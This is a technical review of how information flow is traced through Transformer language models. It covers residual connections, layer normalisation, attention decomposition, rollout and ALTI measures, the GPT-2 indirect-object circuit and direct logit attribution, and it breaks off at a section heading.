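# Tracing information flow through Transformers: the difficulties posed by residual connections, layer normalisation and multi-head attention

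## The Transformer as a graph, and what it means to trace information through it

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Nearly all of its many components work by computing a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and adding it to a running total. Tracing information flow means working back through those additions to find how much each input word and each component contributed to the prediction.

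Tracing information is difficult because the model does more than add each component's contribution to a running total. It also rescales the copy of the total that each component reads (or, in some models, the total itself), and for each new text it recomputes how strongly each word feeds into the others. How much one contribution counts therefore depends on the rest. People often want to trace information for practical reasons. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) mentions finding the passages that support a generated statement, identifying biases, and checking whether a model's explanation of its own answer is accurate.

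### One token through one layer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, arrives at "Mary" as the continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This input has fourteen tokens. For each one, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

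From here on the model keeps one running vector per position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers adds to the stream twice. First, an attention block adds a vector that draws on the current position and others. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, adds a vector computed from the current position alone. The model adds each block's output to its input, so the earlier content stays in the sum. This addition is called the residual connection. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position (here the final "to") into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

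If $x$ is the stream at one position when it enters a layer, and $x'$ the stream when it leaves, the equation that Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, give for GPT-2 amounts to two steps:

$$a = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = a + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(a))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Meta's Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

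Where a model normalises matters a good deal for tracing. GPT-2 and Llama normalise the copy of the stream that a block reads and leave the stream itself alone. At the end of GPT-2 small, the stream at any position is therefore exactly the sum of the embedding, the outputs of 144 attention heads (twelve per layer), the outputs of twelve feed-forward layers and some constant bias vectors. BERT, a bidirectional Google model from 2018, normalises after the addition, so $a = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$. Each normalisation in BERT rescales everything the model has accumulated so far, so a method that divides up the GPT-2 sum needs changes to work on BERT.

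### What an attention head adds

An attention head at position $i$ projects the stream at $i$ to a short vector, the query, and projects the stream at each position $j$ to two more, a key and a value. In GPT-2 small each has 64 entries. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ comes from the match between query and key:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

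The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over $j$. In GPT-2, $j$ runs over the current position and the earlier ones; in BERT it runs over the whole sentence. In the usual account the head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, moved that last multiplication inside the sum:

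$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the head's input at position $j$ (in GPT-2, the normalised stream), and $W_V$ and $b_V$ are the head's value matrix and bias. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so a head's output is exactly a sum of vectors, one for each position it attends to.

The same trick separates the heads from one another. In the original description of the Transformer, the layer stacks the averaged values $z^1, \ldots, z^H$ of its $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into $H$ blocks, one for the entries of each head:

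$$[z^1, \ldots, z^H]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h z^h W_O^h$$

Each row of the large matrix multiplies one entry of the stacked vector, and each entry belongs to one head, so the heads' numbers don't mix before the addition. Stacking only makes the computation faster. Together, the two results mean that an attention layer adds $\sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$ at position $i$, plus a bias that belongs to no head or token. For the final "to" in the example, this sum has 12 × 14 = 168 separate vectors in a single layer.

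Elhage and colleagues also observe from this form that the query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how it adds it at the destination. With the weights $\alpha$ fixed, the output is linear in the vectors $x_j$ and can be split exactly into a contribution from each. But the weights depend on the input, through a product of two streams followed by a softmax. Many tracing methods treat them as constants taken from the run under study, which is convenient but leaves out the computation that produced them.

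### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In the formula above, a large attention weight on a short vector $f(x_j)$ adds very little, so the weights alone can mislead as a measure of importance. Researchers have often read them that way because they are easy to plot and sum to one. Kobayashi and colleagues found this mismatch on a large scale in BERT. On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, the separator token [SEP] received very large attention weights, as earlier work had reported, but its transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The two factors largely cancelled, so [SEP] contributed little even though a plot of the weights would have ranked it highest.

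The wider dispute began with older, recurrent networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested BiLSTMs with a single attention layer. They found that the attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the effect of leaving words out. On most datasets, the average rank correlation with gradients was below 0.5. They could also substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. For one negative film review, the top weight moved from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the substitutions as evidence. They argued that a trained part of the model computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had built substitutes for each text separately, without showing that any model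 would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the original one false. When they trained whole models to produce alternative weights, the alternatives were less extreme and mostly less useful. A simple word-by-word classifier of film reviews scored 0.905 (F1) with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, though the two performed equally well on a medical dataset.

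None of this transfers directly to Transformers. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out, the debate mostly concerned classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas a Transformer has many heads in many layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. The most useful evidence on language models probably comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who learned a coefficient for each head from experiments that removed random parts of the input. The weighted combination of heads predicted the effect of removals on new texts about as well as methods that run many removals per text, while a plain average over heads was sometimes quite inaccurate. Attention weights therefore carry information about influence, but one has to learn which heads to rely on.

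### Three questions and two graphs

"Where did this prediction come from?" can mean several things. Someone may want to know which tokens mattered, for instance whether the second "John" had any effect on the answer "Mary", or which components mattered, such as the heads that raised the score of "Mary". They may also want to know which components used the output of which others, for instance whether a head in layer 9 relied on a head in layer 8, and whether that head's output reached it through its query, key or value. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) complain in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that each question has its own tool with its own assumptions, so the answers are hard to relate. A score for a token and a score for a head may not measure the same quantity.

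For questions about tokens, researchers mostly work with an attention graph. It has one node for every position at every layer, and an edge from position $j$ in one layer to position $i$ in the next carries the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, usually averaged over the heads. The residual connection adds an edge from each position to the same position in the next layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes the standard method, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), which replaces the matrix of attention weights $A$ with $0.5A + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If "to" attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.6, the edge between them gets 0.3, and "to" keeps 0.5 from its own earlier state plus half of any weight it gives itself. Attention rollout, one of the best-known tracing methods, multiplies these matrices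 across layers. It assumes the same even split in every layer of every model, without measuring it.

The nodes of a component graph are attention heads and feed-forward layers. The graph is dense because the residual stream carries every output forward, connecting each component directly to all later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and twelve feed-forward layers, which together with the embedding and the final output give 11,611 edges. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which is necessary for understanding how one head affects another, raises the number to 32,491. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. They also track positions, so a node in their circuit is a head at a given token.

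### Attribution, intervention and the tests

An attribution method divides the output of an unmodified run of the model into contributions from its parts. The simplest method for components uses the fact that the final residual stream is the sum of their outputs. To explain why GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", it takes the dot product of each component's output with the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". If the scale of the last normalisation is held fixed at its value from that run, these products add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from constant bias terms.

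An intervention changes part of the model's computation and runs the model again to measure the causal effect, which need not match the share of credit that attribution assigns. Chen and colleagues found a clear example in GPT-2 small. Their attributions gave first-layer components high credit on prompts like the one about Mary and John, but about as much on control prompts, where no name repeats and the task therefore disappears. The heads that earlier interventions had singled out lost much of their credit on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act rather like a constant, contributing a lot on every prompt without determining any particular answer. Attribution from a single run would not have revealed this without a comparison to the matched control prompts.

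The standard intervention on internal values is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, inserts it into a run on a second prompt, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and measures how the prediction changes. The difference between the prompts determines what the experiment tests. If they differ only in a name, the patch changes only information that depends on that name. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen connection, so the altered output reaches only one receiver, such as the queries of a later head. All other heads keep their original values up to that point.

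Researchers can also knock out a component without a specific second prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced a component's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information that varies with the names and keeps what comes from the sentence's grammar. Setting the output to zero gave them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant.

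For scores on tokens, the usual checks alter the input. Token replacement swaps a token for another word or for a neutral stand-in such as a mask token or a vector of zeros. If the tokens with high scores really mattered, replacing them should change the prediction more than replacing the rest. Two common measures delete tokens outright. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the model's prediction on the full text $x$, and $r_k$ the top $k$ per cent of tokens by score. Ferrando and colleagues combine the following differences over several values of $k$ up to 50:

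- Comprehensiveness: $f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)$, the drop after deleting the top tokens. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency: $f(x) - f(r_k)$, the drop after deleting everything else. Lower is better.

Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident that a review is negative. Its confidence falls to 40 per cent without the top tenth of the words, but only to 90 per cent with those words alone. Comprehensiveness at that cut-off is therefore 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good results.

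Such scores measure faithfulness, the agreement between an attribution and what happens when something changes. But a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the drop may come from the input being unusual. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests favour attribution methods that themselves alter the input. Replacing "John" with another name avoids much of this problem, but it only works where a natural substitute exists.

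### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, a task in which one of two names reappears as the giver and the model must predict the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model. This figure is probably lower because of the scoring, since it is easier for the right name to outrank the other name than to be the model's first choice among all tokens.

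The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads in seven groups. Sixteen of the heads, in five of the groups, form the main route. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the Induction Heads |
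| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-Inhibition Heads (0.10: keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-Inhibition Heads (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the Name Movers |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

The route starts at "went", where the Previous Token Heads record that the token before was "John". At the second "John", the query of an Induction Head matches that record in the key at "went". The Induction Head and the Duplicate Token Heads then add a signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. The S-Inhibition Heads move this signal through their values to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the Name Movers. As a result, the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than to either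 "John", and copy "Mary" into the output. Of the remaining ten heads, two push against the right answer and eight are backups that take over when the Name Movers are removed.

The connection into the queries is the easiest to miss, because the S-Inhibition Heads influence the answer by changing where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues measured its effect with activation patching, replacing the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads with outputs from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the information about the repeated name's position brought the difference to −0.99, while reversing only the information about which name it was brought it to 1.77. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name appears and,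 to a lesser extent, which name it is.

With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference was still 87 per cent of the full model's. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether their logit differences still agree. Removing randomly chosen heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst choices found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference, so the account is incomplete. It did help Wang and colleagues to predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4 per cent of the time.

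Katz and Belinkov ran the original prompt through the same model and converted intermediate vectors directly into vocabulary probabilities. Converted by itself, the attention output of layer 10 ranked "John" first and "Mary" second, at around 2 per cent. After the model added that output to the residual stream, the sum gave "Mary" a probability of almost 93 per cent.

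## Residual connections: dividing a vector between what was carried over and what was added

Residual connections make the final vector a sum, so researchers can examine its terms separately. But they also complicate tracing by letting information skip any block, so what a block writes can reach the output directly or through any selection of later blocks. To follow these routes, a method has to decide how much of each vector the model carried over and how much the latest block added. Researchers have measured this share in several ways, with widely different results.

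### One sum, many routes

Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what a block writes stays there until another block removes it. Blocks write to the stream and read from it through matrices, so multiplying an early block's output matrix by a later block's input matrix describes the direct connection between the two, however many blocks lie in between.

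To work out all the routes, Elhage and colleagues take a model that has only attention layers, and leave out layer normalisation. They also freeze the attention weights, so that each head becomes a linear map. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings at all positions and $H_1$ the sum of the maps of all heads in layer 1. The first layer turns $x_0$ into $x_0 + H_1x_0$, or $(I + H_1)x_0$. After two layers the stream is

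$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1)\,x_0 = x_0 + H_1x_0 + H_2x_0 + H_2H_1x_0$$

The term $x_0$ has passed through no heads. By itself, it can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The two middle terms have each passed through one head. The last term contains information that a head in layer 1 moved and a head in layer 2 moved again. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token together copy from two tokens back.

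With twelve heads per layer, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are each sums of twelve maps, so the two-layer model has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, which is 13². Each further layer multiplies the number of terms by 13, since a route either goes through one of the twelve heads or skips the layer. GPT-2 small, with twelve layers of twelve heads, has 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, chains of heads. This count excludes the feed-forward layers and the choice of token positions along each route.

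Most of these chains are long, with 77 per cent skipping at most one layer. Only 9,649 contain two heads or fewer, so the problem would be much smaller if short chains accounted for most of the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model. They recorded the attention weights, then ran the model again with those weights fixed, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the stream in its place, so that every head received only the embeddings. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which included chains of one head, and a further run included chains of two. The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next measured how much the longer chains contributed.

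Chains of two heads added little. This is weak evidence about deep models, and Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models. Fixing the attention weights also excludes any influence one head has on where another attends, and that influence was the decisive connection in the circuit for "Mary" and "John".

Feed-forward layers also prevent the expansion into separate terms, because they apply a non-linear function whose output for a sum of two vectors isn't the sum of its outputs for each. In practice, methods that follow tokens work with the attention graph rather than listing the chains. They store each layer's edges as a table of shares, and each table needs an entry for the residual connection.

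### Where the half-and-half rule comes from

The rule that attention rollout uses for this entry comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They write $V_l$ for the vectors at all positions in layer $l$ and describe the attention layer as

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + AV_l = (A + I)V_l$$

where $A$ contains the attention weights, averaged over the heads. Each row of $A$ sums to 1, and so does each row of the identity matrix $I$. The rows of $A + I$ therefore sum to 2, and dividing by 2 turns them back into proportions: $0.5A + 0.5I$.

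So the equal split follows only from how the two matrices are scaled. The equation also leaves out the value and output matrices, treating attention as if it averaged the stream vectors themselves. If it did, the update might well be about as large as the vector it joins, but real heads transform the vectors they read and can make them much shorter or longer. The rule also treats all heads as equally important and ignores layer normalisation and the feed-forward layer.

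Abnar and Zuidema wanted a method that needs only attention weights and works for any model that has them. They advised caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions, and they tested it only on models in which every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier positions, they expected the method to give the first tokens too much credit unless it is corrected for how many positions can attend to each token.

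An error in the share assigned to the residual connection grows with depth. In the six-layer model that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the residual connections faded from the rollout maps in the higher layers. Much of this fading comes from the rollout rule, under which a route that stays on the residual connections loses half its weight at every layer. In any model, such a route has 1.6 per cent of its weight left after six layers.

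### Measuring the share in BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, replaced the assumption with a measurement. They extended their earlier method, which had looked only at the vectors that attention moves, to the whole attention block of BERT: attention, the residual connection and the normalisation that follows. The output $y_i$ at position $i$ splits exactly into a part from other positions, a part from position $i$ itself and a constant bias, provided one takes the normalisation scale from the observed run. The part from position $i$ includes both what the residual connection carried over and what the token received by attending to itself. The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

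$$r_i = \frac{\lVert y_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert y_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\rVert + \lVert y_{i \leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

A ratio of 20 per cent means that the part from the context is a quarter as long as the part from the token itself.

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for every token and layer in 32 models: BERT in five sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starts, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. Their main results come from 992 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, and they repeated the analysis on film reviews, news and sentence pairs from ten genres. They also calculated the share of context in four simpler ways. The table gives the averages.

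| What the measure takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention moves | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with the half-and-half rule | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, including the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, including the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

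The half-and-half figures are necessarily half of those for attention weights alone, so they contain no new information about the residual connection. Measuring the carried-over vector reduces the share of context to less than half of these figures. All of these are averages, however, and under the last measure the share for single tokens in BERT-base ranges from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent, which no fixed number could capture.

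Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, which helps explain why the update is so small. In BERT-tiny, which has far fewer layers, the matrices lengthen the vector by a factor of 1.86, and the share of context is 37 per cent, against 15 per cent in BERT-large. The heads also give much of their attention to tokens whose transformed vectors are short, as the earlier results on [SEP] showed. The normalisation then reduces the share of context a little further, because its learned scale shrinks the attention output more than the carried-over vector.

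The choice of share makes a large difference over twelve layers. Under the half-and-half rule, a token in BERT-base keeps 51.4 per cent of itself per layer on average. If every layer kept that share, 0.03 per cent of the original token would remain in place at the end. At the measured 81.2 per cent, about 8 per cent would remain. The higher figure fits earlier work, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, in which researchers could often recover the input token from BERT's internal vector at the same position.

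BERT's training favours preserving its inputs. It learns to fill in masked words, but most of the tokens it receives are neither masked nor wrong, and for those the best output is the token itself. In the middle and later layers, the share of context is higher at masked positions, at 19 to 30 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. A model that predicts the next word can't succeed by reproducing the current one, so the BERT figures may not apply to it. The figures also exclude the feed-forward layers, which have their own residual connection.

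Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that context's small contribution explains why other researchers could remove or flatten many of BERT's attention patterns with little loss in performance. That seems plausible, but the ratio can't establish it, because a short vector may still determine a prediction if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

### Length, distance and direction

Ferrando and colleagues kept this division of the attention block but objected to measuring the parts by their length, first because length ignores direction. The output vectors of BERT's attention blocks all point in broadly similar directions, but the parts that make up each output point in much more varied directions, especially in the early layers. Two parts of equal length can therefore affect the output very differently, with one adding to it along its final direction and the other subtracting from it.

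The second objection is that a few entries in these models' vectors have disproportionately large values. The usual Euclidean length squares every entry, which gives the large ones even more influence. Suppose one entry of a 768-number vector is 30 and all the others are 1. The large entry supplies 54 per cent of the squared length, but less than 4 per cent of the sum of absolute values, known as the L1 norm.

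Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), scores each part by how close it comes to the whole. Let $T_i(x_j)$ be the part of output $y_i$ that comes from position $j$, with the carried-over vector included when $j = i$. The contribution of position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

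Before the division, a part scores highest if it is identical to the output and scores zero if it is no closer to the output than the zero vector is. If each of the part's entries is smaller in absolute value than the corresponding entry of the output, the difference inside the brackets is the sum of the absolute values of the part's entries, counted as positive where their sign agrees with the output's and negative where it doesn't.

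A two-entry stream is enough to compare the measures. Suppose the carried-over vector is (4, 0) and a block adds (−1, 2), which gives (3, 2). The half-and-half rule assigns 50 per cent to the carried-over vector regardless of these values. The two parts have lengths 4 and √5, or about 2.24, so the carried-over share by length is 4/6.24, or 64 per cent.

For L1 proximity, the output has an L1 length of 3 + 2 = 5. The carried-over vector is 1 + 2 = 3 away from the output and scores 5 − 3 = 2. The update is 4 away and scores 1, so the carried-over share is two thirds. Another option is to project each part onto the output by taking its dot product with the output and dividing by the output's squared Euclidean length. This gives the carried-over vector 12/13, or 92 per cent, and the update 1/13.

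The table also shows the result if the block adds (2, 1) instead. This update is the same length as the first but points mostly in the same direction as the carried-over vector.

| Measure | Carried-over share, update (−1, 2) | Carried-over share, update (2, 1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half rule | 50% | 50% | What if both parts always counted equally? |
| Length | 64% | 64% | How long is each part, whatever its direction? |
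| L1 proximity | 67% | 57% | How near does each part alone come to the result? |
| Projection | 92% | 65% | How much of the result, along its own direction, does each part supply? |

Length can't distinguish the two updates, while proximity and projection both give a higher score to the one that points along the result. Projection's shares always add up to the whole without adjustment, though one of them can be negative. ALTI sets negative scores to zero, which makes its numbers easy to use as proportions but hides that a part worked against the result.

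L1 proximity also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole example 45 degrees anticlockwise raises the carried-over share for the first update from 67 to 100 per cent, although the vectors keep the same lengths and the same angles between them. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream in their simplified Transformer, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. BERT's normalisation treats each entry separately, so its axes aren't arbitrary, but part of an L1 score may still reflect how the model happens to arrange its numbers.

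None of the four shares describes how a later component uses the result. If a head reads only the second entry of (3, 2), its input comes entirely from the update, because the carried-over vector has a zero there. A head that reads only the first entry receives 4 from the carried-over vector and −1 from the update. The right division therefore depends on which component reads the vector, and a single share per layer can't account for that.

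### Does a better share produce better token scores?

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by multiplying its tables across layers, as rollout does, and deleting the tokens with the highest scores. Each entry below gives comprehensiveness, the average fall in BERT's confidence after the deletions. SST-2 contains short film reviews, and IMDB contains long ones. In the agreement task, the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural. Integrated gradients, the last method, adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral text to the real one, and doesn't use attention.

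| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half rule (rollout) | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Vector lengths | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Proximity, Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| Proximity, L1 distance (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |

Replacing attention weights and the fixed share with vector lengths helps, but on the film reviews, replacing length with proximity helps most. Switching from Euclidean to L1 distance matters much less in BERT and makes no real difference in the agreement task. The objection about direction therefore seems to matter more than the one about outlying entries. In RoBERTa, L1 distance has a clearer advantage, with 0.269 on SST-2 against 0.230 for Euclidean distance.

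Sufficiency, where lower is better, mostly shows the same pattern. On SST-2 it falls from 0.270 with rollout to 0.180 with lengths and 0.044 with ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI beat integrated gradients by 58 per cent on comprehensiveness and 38 per cent on sufficiency across the models and datasets they tried. They also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and the tokens ALTI picked out varied less across the ten than those picked out by the gradient methods. This is a useful sign of stability, but it doesn't show that ALTI picked out the right tokens.

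These experiments test only the final scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the share at any one layer is right. ALTI also ignores the classifier that turns BERT's last vector into an answer. It can identify words that contributed to that vector, but unlike integrated gradients, it can't show whether they pushed the classifier towards a positive or a negative review. All the models in the comparison belong to the BERT family, so the results don't establish how well the method works on a model that generates text.

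### Large decoder models

Since modern decoders don't normalise the stream itself, it can grow from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if $L$ updates have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After a hundred such updates, the stream has a length of about 10. The next update makes up 9 per cent by length and 1 per cent by projection, while the half-and-half rule would still assign it 50 per cent. A late layer would need to write much longer vectors to have the same influence as the first layers.

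In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) divided the length of each block's output in Llama 3.1 70B by the length of the stream it joins, mostly using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Unlike Kobayashi's mixing ratio, it counts everything an attention layer adds, including what a token takes from itself. Still, the relative size of the update changes so much with depth that assuming a fixed share is as doubtful for a large decoder as for BERT.

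The ratio also leaves out direction. Csordás and colleagues found that around the same midpoint, the updates went from pointing partly against the stream to pointing partly along it. In models that retrieve documents, by contrast, *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (2025) found that the feed-forward networks made large contributions in the last six layers, where all the components pointed partly against the stream.

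Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the computations of later layers much less than skipping an early one, and had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting. They seem to refine the current prediction without preparing anything for later use. An update that is small relative to the residual stream can therefore be important for the output, and a method that ranks layers only by the size of their updates would underrate such layers.

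### Models that replace the single sum

Some recent models no longer have one residual stream. Hyper-connections keep several streams per token, and at each block the model learns how to combine them into an input, how to distribute the output among them and how to mix them with one another. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes the update as

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}X_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}F_l(H_{\text{pre}}X_l)$$

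where each row of $X_l$ is one stream and $F_l$ is the block. In the ordinary case, the carried-over vector arrives unchanged. Here $H_{\text{res}}$ can alter it at every step, so even a route that skips all the blocks needs a calculation. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, reported that this freedom made training unstable, and restricted the mixing. In the resulting design, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as part of the DeepSeek-V4 models, the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ can't be negative and its rows and columns each sum to 1.

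Because of the restriction on the columns, mixing moves content between the streams but leaves their total unchanged. The total therefore still grows by simple addition, with a learned weight on each block's output. Knowing the total isn't enough to trace what a block reads, since each block draws on the streams in its own proportions. *Ablate and Rescue* accordingly warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. In practice, though, the model may differ less from a single-stream one than the equation suggests. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that after an early stage, the streams often hardly mixed, and that most of the signal gathered in one of them.

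Attention residuals change how earlier outputs are weighted in the residual sum. In a standard decoder, every earlier output enters the stream with the same weight, and each one's share shrinks as the stream grows. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the Kimi team, a Chinese AI developer, introduced attention residuals because of this dilution. In their design, each block's input is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights from a softmax over depth. A version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each group of layers and applies the weights to the group sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using this version in a large language model, with four Transformer layers per group.

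The model computes an explicit weight for each source, but these weights alone do not solve the problem of the residual share. In the equations in *Depth Memory* (2026), the model normalises the earlier outputs only when it calculates the weights, and then uses those weights to add up the original vectors. A source with a large weight can still contribute very little if its vector is short, as [SEP] did in BERT.

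## Contributions that cancel, are erased or are replaced

Some components read a vector that an earlier component wrote to the residual stream and write something close to its negative, which largely cancels it. Others contribute little in a normal run but much more once a researcher removes an earlier component. In both cases the stream is still the exact sum of everything written to it, but removing a component can change the prediction by much less than one would expect from its term in that sum.

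### Direct logit attribution

To measure a component's share of a prediction, researchers mostly use direct logit attribution, the calculation described earlier for "Mary" and "John". Let $c_i$ be the vector that component $i$ writes at the final position, $u$ the direction that raises the logit of the predicted token, and $S$ the number by which the last normalisation divides the stream, frozen at its value from the run. Then

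$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = \frac{c_i \cdot u}{S}$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that this number is also the component's direct causal effect, which is how far the logit would fall if one deleted $c_i$ and held $S$ and every other component's output at their original values. The total effect is how far the logit would fall if everything downstream were recomputed after the deletion.

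Writing the residual stream as an exact sum doesn't guarantee anything about what an intervention will do. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each term in the sum is a non-linear function of earlier ones, so changing one term changes those that follow. One can even write a network without residual connections as a sum over its layers, by giving every layer except the last a weight of zero.

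### A head whose output disappears

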